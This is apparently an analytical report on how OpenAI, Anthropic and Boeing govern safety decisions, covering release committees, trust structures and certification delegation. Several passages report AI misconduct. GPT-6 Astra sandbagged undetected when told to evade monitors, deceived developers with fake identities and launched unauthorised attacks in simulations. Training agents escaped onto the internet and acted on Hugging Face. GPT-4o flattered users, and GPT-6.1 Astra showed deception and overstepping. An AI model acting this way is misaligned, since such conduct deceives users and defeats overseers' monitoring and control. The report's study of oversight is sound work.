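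OpenAI faced a harder choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had designated the model as its first at the Critical level for hacking. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a widely used web browser with some of its usual protections missing, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In external tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

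OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. According to the system card, it was then "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards sufficed for a public launch. The committee could have halted the launch and evidently let it go ahead, but this doesn't show how closely it examined the case.

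OpenAI did publish unwelcome findings. When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain anything incriminating. OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra better aligned overall, meaning more likely to stay within the limits people set for it. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The two assessments used different tests, so both may be correct, but the institute published its findings more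 than three weeks after the release.

Not For Private Gain also objects to how OpenAI set the standard. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical without having written them. It had therefore defined the danger level in advance, but worked out what protection would be adequate while the model was awaiting release. OpenAI had acknowledged the gap on 18 August, when it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

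### The compliance review of September 2026

In the same review, Not For Private Gain assessed each of OpenAI's commitments to the two states and reached the following verdicts on 20 of them.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation appoints the company's directors; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right; the chair's access to board meetings |
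| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | A second director who serves only the foundation; the first annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions on the mission alone; resources for the foundation; independence of the company's directors |

Not For Private Gain presumed compliance where it had found no sign of a breach, often because the relevant facts were secret. For example, the contract behind the committee's approval right is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what it covers. OpenAI also has not said publicly how it defines "safety and security", although both the approval right and the ban on considering profit depend on that definition.

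Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists entirely of part-time directors, who without their own staff must rely on evidence from the company they oversee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree, so the foundation could demand more. But nine of the ten people who would make that demand also ran the company.

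The review's most serious criticism is about models OpenAI had not released. From May 2026, AI agents in training found ways onto the internet and exchanged messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 actions there over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

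Blocking a release could not have prevented this. The committee's authority also covers model development, but Not For Private Gain leaves open whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Staff have to decide within hours whether to stop a test, and directors who meet occasionally cannot make that decision. The directors can, however, require that certain events stop a test automatically and are reported to someone outside the research team.

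In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Under Californian law, the company can be fined up to a million dollars for each violation of it. According to Not For Private Gain, the new policy omits several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. It also applies largely to models used outside the company. OpenAI chose the wording of the policy that California can enforce, and kept its stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework, which it can revise by itself.

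Six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. Two directors appointed to both boards in July run companies that also buy from OpenAI. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. The commercial ties do not prove that anyone judged a release dishonestly, and people who understand the industry usually have some connection with it.

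OpenAI addressed one of the complaints later in September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop training on human feedback, and advised the US government body that tests advanced models. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes him as joining both boards. In his government work, he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI to avoid a conflict of interest, so the government loses an experienced evaluator.

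His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition of two directors who serve only the foundation. California's memorandum refers to a "current" foundation director, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in 2025, though Not For Private Gain does not read it that way. If the committee's other members have not changed since 2024, it now has two people who serve only the foundation and three who also serve the company, and those three could still win a simple majority vote.

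### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure to act on a warning came before any of these agreements. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon found the new version excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and endorsed people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It explained the mistake in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

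During training, a model learns to produce more of the kinds of answers that receive high scores. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of people using the old one. Both results looked good. Some expert testers who had talked with the model at length reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the new version.

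The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval in the trial. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both, so the second result did little to confirm the first. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more useful than it seemed because it was independent of those measures. The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem either, since its categories covered dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

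The release was an override, because OpenAI went ahead against the impressions of some of its own experts. It does not look like capture, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, despite some embarrassment, and published an account that included the testers' warning. A party with lasting control over the evidence would have had little reason to do either. OpenAI more likely weighed the evidence poorly, and commercial interest probably influenced how it did so. A company needs something close to user approval to grow, and it will easily trust a measure that also predicts its sales.

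OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users went well. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to experts who test the model by talking with it, and invite some users to try updates early. These changes would give the testers more influence but no veto, and the same people would still make the decision. The power in clause 11 to halt a model that meets all the formal thresholds would suit a case like GPT-4o, provided someone told the committee about the testers' doubts.

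Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

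Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, since rivals have strong incentives to release their own models and OpenAI might choose differently next time. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. Altman would neither appoint nor pay the officials who decided, but they would still need evidence about the model, and much of it would come from the company. Under the present rules, Altman could have approved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the committee would then have had to decide whether to halt the release over his objection, though Kolter's testimony does not describe any such conflict.

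## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most of the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to avoid this conflict by letting people who own none of its stock choose most of its directors. These people are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose main right is to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees therefore hold part of the fifth duty, setting the rules, but only indirectly, since they choose the directors and not the managers who release models.

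At an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that this arrangement serves the public poorly if a company's products can badly harm people who have no contract with it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but that legal form gives no one except stockholders a way to make them do so. Anthropic wanted the trust to provide accountability to the public in extreme cases, for example by making sure the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

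### The design of 2023

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, write that the trust could at first elect one of five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it thought a young company works best with few parties involved, and because it wanted time to correct an untried design.

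Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the directors and the chief executive. They serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often. The short terms also make trustees less independent, even though fellow trustees elect them.

The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid plainly excessive expense. It must warn the trustees before taking certain steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, in October 2026 these steps included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

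Anthropic and its lawyers provided three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained its majority, the trustees and the directors could also do so. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, a provision Anthropic called a "failsafe". The company did not say how large the supermajority had to be, but AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the numbers in 2024, after its author obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware.

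Under that charter, stockholders could approve a change with either 75 percent of all votes, excluding the trust's, or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the earliest investors' shares and the other investors' voting shares. In November 2025, the first threshold would rise to 85 percent, and the second route would require 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the earliest investors' shares and 75 percent of the other investors' voting shares.

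The charter also required the consent of three quarters of the board. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have to vote to weaken the trust. AI Lab Watch considered this strong protection against changes to the charter. But the trust also depends on a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### Appointments and vacancies

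The trustees have used their powers slowly. AI Lab Watch expected them to elect their first director in September 2023, but their choice, Jay Kreps, became public only in May 2024. By AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter, the trust gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined a board that had grown to seven. This met Anthropic's four-year deadline, but the trustees had left their most important power partly unused for about 17 months.

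The majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees could have restored their majority with a single appointment but did not do so for at least four months.

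The trust itself has had vacancies. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's safety committee, left the following April. The trust had filled neither seat when the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* appeared. Two more of the original trustees had left by January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. In July, Anthropic (2026) named Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

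Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs filled one of two empty seats when he joined in October. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee, but a possible job at Anthropic is also a financial interest, and a rule against owning stock does not remove it.

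The other two trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The description fits the four trustees, none of whom, unlike Christiano, made a career in AI safety research. They may still choose directors well, but they would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic's managers had drawn the right conclusion from a technical test, and would have to rely on advice, much of it from the company.

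### The structure at the public offering

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has no vote except where the law requires one, and its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors.

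The founders received most of the remaining votes through Class F, another single share. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Class F pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date.

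Anthropic's seven founders together own about a tenth of the company but control a majority of the general vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and a founder can keep a say in the controlling vote after giving away 98 percent of their own shares.

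Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At Anthropic, however, the founders' votes cannot elect most of the board.

The failsafe remained after the offering, but in a different form. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders vote through Class E, which covers only limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these votes as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Stokel-Walker stresses that the structure is hard to change because several parties must substantially agree, though on Mowshowitz's account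 those parties need not include the trustees.

| | 2023 design | November 2026 offering |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Remaining directors | Common stockholders and investors fill separate seats | The founders' 50.1 percent normally decides all three |
| Founders' voting power | Depends on the shares they own | 50.1 percent on general matters, however few shares they own |
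| Employees' role in changing the trust | None as a separate group | Votes through Class E |
| Changing the trust without the trustees | A supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Outside investors lost the most power. Under the old rules, they had their own board seat, and the founders needed their votes to override the trust. The change protects the mission from investors who want quicker profits, but it also means those investors can no longer block the founders from weakening the trust.

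### Founders against trustees

Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei has become careless about security and should be replaced. They cannot dismiss him themselves, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The four directors they elect could outvote the other three and replace him. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The founders' 50.1 percent would not help Amodei at this stage, because Class F carries no vote on the trust's four seats.

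The founders could then try to take away the trust's powers, but they would need the employees' support. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they would also have a formal vote. Many of them may care about the mission, but the employees deciding the dispute would also depend on the company for their pay, and the founders, as managers, would have largely hired them and influenced who stayed.

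All this assumes the trust has filled its four seats. If one is empty, the directors could split three to three over another matter, such as a security budget, and Amodei would break the tie.

### Shareholders against the mission

Suppose Anthropic delays a profitable model for safety reasons, and a group of investment funds wants directors who will release it. The funds would lose even if every other public shareholder supported them, because all Class A shares together carry at most 49.9 percent of the vote. But if the founders cannot agree, their holding company must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70 percent of Class A votes favoured the funds' candidates, those candidates would then also get 70 percent of the founders' votes and win, though they could take only three of the seven seats.

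The funds would not gain control by waiting for the founders to leave, either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once Class F expires, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Shareholders would then need years to replace every director they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority. Shareholders could sue, but the law allows directors to balance profit against other interests, so they would find it hard to win merely by showing that the delay cost money.

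The public has less recourse at Anthropic than at OpenAI if the founders neglect the mission. According to Morley and colleagues, the parties who can enforce the trust's terms are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. At OpenAI, California's attorney general can enforce a written agreement about the company's safety committee.

Shareholders can also influence Anthropic by selling their stock. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of any stock employees own. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand, which should protect it from short-term pressure, but had committed to spending roughly 800 billion on computing power. It will have to earn or raise most of that money regardless of the trustees' views.

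Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, considers this need for capital stronger than any of the legal structures. She compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of financial interest. Anthropic's prospectus provides some support for this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the company will not slow frontier model development on its own and wants any such limits to apply across the industry.

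OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against such a sweeping conclusion, although a company can more easily give up one model than a year of growth. The three companies also compete for the same customers and computing power. If they behave alike, the trust may be too weak to matter, or it may not yet have faced a case extreme enough to act on. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, so similar behaviour in ordinary times is weak evidence about what the trustees would do in an emergency.

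### Safety staff against management

Disputes over releases are the hardest to trace to a final decision-maker. Anthropic's testers might think a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, while their managers consider the safeguards sufficient. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Unless someone escalates the dispute, it is decided by the managers, who also control the testers' careers.

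The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The trust appointed Narasimhan and, as loops infers from the list of seats, Liddell, so they are more independent of the founders than an internal review team would be. The reports on the filing do not describe the committee as having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has. The full board can overrule the chief executive, but a director must first learn of the testers' objection.

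The trustees may learn of a release even later, unless a manager or director tells them. They receive advance notice of the transfer of a capable model, but selling access to a model that stays on the company's own servers does not obviously count as a transfer. They can ask for the test results if they know there is something to ask about. If they disagree with the release, they can advise against it or replace directors, but Anthropic could start selling the model before the new directors meet. METR, an outside evaluation group, has reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from its models but has no vote on a release.

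Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust mentioned only a right to receive notice of certain actions. Some press accounts make the trust sound more powerful. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes it as able to block important decisions. loops supposes that the trust would stop an action it had been notified of through its directors, which works only if they are in office, agree with the trustees and have time to act.

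### The failsafe and its critics

Anthropic has called the trust an experiment from the beginning, and in 2023 it declined to recommend the design to others before seeing how it worked. It argues that the trust needs a failsafe because few people get something so new right the first time. The five trustees choose their own successors, so if they became incompetent or fell under an outside group's influence, the company might be stuck with them indefinitely without a way to override them. Anthropic also wanted the trust to be hard to dismantle when the stakes were high, so it made the required supermajorities grow as the trust gained power.

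That is a good reason to let somebody override the trustees, but not a reason to include the founders, whose decisions the trustees most need to check. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well be, but a safeguard against their mistakes cannot rest on that assumption. Requiring the employees' consent helps, but requiring the consent of an outside party, such as a state attorney general, would help more.

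The selection of trustees has also drawn criticism. Frazier calls it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees choose their successors, so all later appointments trace back to the company's own choices.

These doubts were hard to settle when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised them in 2024, because the size of the supermajority and the terms of the trust agreement were secret. The charter later revealed the size of the supermajority, but in early October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The voting agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which could matter more than the number of seats.

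AI Lab Watch also feared that stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to subvert it. Its author later heard, but had not verified, that this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules. A passive trust may be the more serious problem. Trustees who leave seats empty or never question management could be failing in their duty, but the company and its large stockholders have the clearest right to sue them, and they have little reason to object to passive trustees.

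## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

At most AI companies, the people who test a model for danger work for the managers who want to release it. American aircraft makers have a similar arrangement, except that some of their employees also act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, and it delegates much of that work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Boeing employees handled most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

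The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is often heated, but its findings about who knew what rest largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

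### Who appoints and pays the delegates

The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that delegates to companies and lets experienced ones choose the delegates. Boeing appointed about 1,500 delegates, supervised them and paid their salaries. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 or 45 staff, by different counts, including about two dozen engineers.

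The FAA can remove a delegate for poor work, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, the agency refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about him. A former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that delegates under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought the newer system lacked that check.

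| | Older individual delegates | Boeing's delegates | Safety team at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The FAA | Boeing | The company |
| Paid by | An employer or client | Boeing | The company |
| Removed by | The FAA | Boeing or, rarely, the FAA | The company |
| Contact with the regulator | Regular and direct | Mostly through Boeing's managers and advisers | Mostly through the company |
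| Power | Approve work for the FAA | Approve work for the FAA | Advise the executives who decide |

Boeing's delegates had more formal power than an AI company's testers. A delegate could use the FAA's legal authority to refuse to approve a design, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Delegates and testers both depend on their company for pay and promotion, as will the internal safety teams that AI companies are forming under a White House accord.

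### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was about to sell a more efficient rival. The new engines were too large for the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

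In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share those documents.

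Boeing also had a financial reason to downplay MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least a million dollars per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise might have cost Boeing nearly 400 million dollars. In June 2013 an employee summarised a meeting at which staff had worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed.

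Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and told the committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators by name and described it as new. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its staff mostly did not understand how the system could fail.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The FAA's test pilots knew about it because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The office that oversaw Boeing's delegates learned of it only after the first crash. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate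 repeatedly or had produced the 10-second result.

Some delegates noticed the weaknesses. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software worked against the pilot, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The delegate did not take the concerns to the FAA. Repeated activation on faulty sensor readings later contributed to both crashes.

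Over the same period, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, going from 28 of 87 tasks (32 percent) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87 percent) by November 2016. The transferred work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. Stricter compliance with the existing rules would therefore not have been enough.

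### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, when certification work on the MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed its delegates about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the delegates who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Of those who had perceived pressure, 80 percent had perceived it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert.

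Roughly 520 delegates, about a third of the total, answered the survey, and 39 percent of them reported pressure. Those under pressure may have been more eager to respond than others, or more afraid to. But even if no one else felt any pressure, about 200 delegates did, more than one in eight of the total. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, said that 97 percent understood how to report pressure, but a delegate can understand the procedure and still fear the consequences of using it.

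Government employees were under pressure too. In an FAA survey of its aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety, though only a quarter of the staff surveyed had replied. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. If the delegates had worked for the government, they would no longer have answered to Boeing's managers, but FAA managers could still have overruled them in Boeing's favor.

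### Which part failed

The clearest failure was in the flow of information. Delegates raised the right questions about MCAS inside Boeing, but by the committee's account, colleagues explained their concerns away. The committee does not describe a manager threatening anyone in those exchanges. Stronger protection from managers therefore probably would not have changed the outcome in June 2016, but a duty to send unresolved safety concerns to the FAA might have changed it. The delegates had no such duty, and the system discouraged them from volunteering information. Their communication with the FAA's engineers went through Boeing's managers and advisers, an arrangement intended partly to spare the agency a stream of inquiries.

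The FAA's division of duties made this silence more dangerous. After it delegated review of the MCAS documents, Boeing's employees produced, checked and approved the evidence. The FAA still made the final decision, but with little independent knowledge of the system. It had intended to delegate low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety, but it relied heavily on Boeing's information to tell them apart. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, so MCAS received less scrutiny. An AI company that rates the danger of its own models could also reduce scrutiny by rating them low, although OpenAI did place GPT-6 Astra in its highest category.

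For a duty to report to work, someone at the FAA would also have had to act on the report. The agency's test pilots knew about the redesign, but this information did not reach the people deciding on the manual, and nobody at the FAA oversaw the whole certification.

The evidence that fear of managers caused the MCAS failure is weaker. The survey shows that this fear was common. It may have kept other delegates from asking questions, and unasked questions would leave no emails for investigators to find.

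### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have done all this work itself. An international review found that its Boeing office had only two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the job. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because the engineers who build a system usually know it best. To replace 1,500 delegates, the FAA would have to hire a large number of specialists, many of them presumably from the companies it regulates. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

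US commercial aviation also became much safer while delegation was in use. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. That record would be very unlikely if the system had routinely approved dangerous aircraft.

The safety record is weaker evidence for the version of delegation that failed. About half of those 20 years had passed before the 2005 programme was fully in force, and the figures do not separate its effect from that of better equipment, training or air traffic control. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines operated the two aircraft that crashed, so the American figures exclude the 346 deaths. The House committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

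The practical dispute is about how much certification work the regulator should keep. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 percent and rely more on later audits. They wanted FAA staff to take a second look at high-risk work before approval, when mistakes cost less to correct. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with so much money at stake would always make the right findings.

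### The reforms and the return of Boeing's authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve new delegates, so Boeing no longer chooses them alone. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners face civil fines if they interfere with a delegate's work, and a company may not stop its delegates from talking to FAA staff. Even with these rules, the company still pays its delegates.

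Congress also gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on delegation. The panel reported in February 2024, more than three years later. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs, or temporary layoffs. Madison's warning about pay therefore still applies, even to FAA-approved delegates. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

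Boeing has since regained a different power, to certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA had taken this over for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA performed the final checks in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could do all of them from the following week, since both sides had reached similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Government inspectors will continue to oversee the factories and spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

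Taking weekly turns with Boeing at checking finished aircraft gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's, which it had lacked for MCAS. But because Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing results, and the checks concern finished aircraft, they show little about whether a delegate would now report a design flaw.

Boeing's delegates have failed to report a problem with finished aircraft before. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, although it was part of the approved design. A delegate agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Now that Boeing does all the final checks again, the FAA could learn more by repeating some of them unannounced.

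## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat and the audits of AI companies

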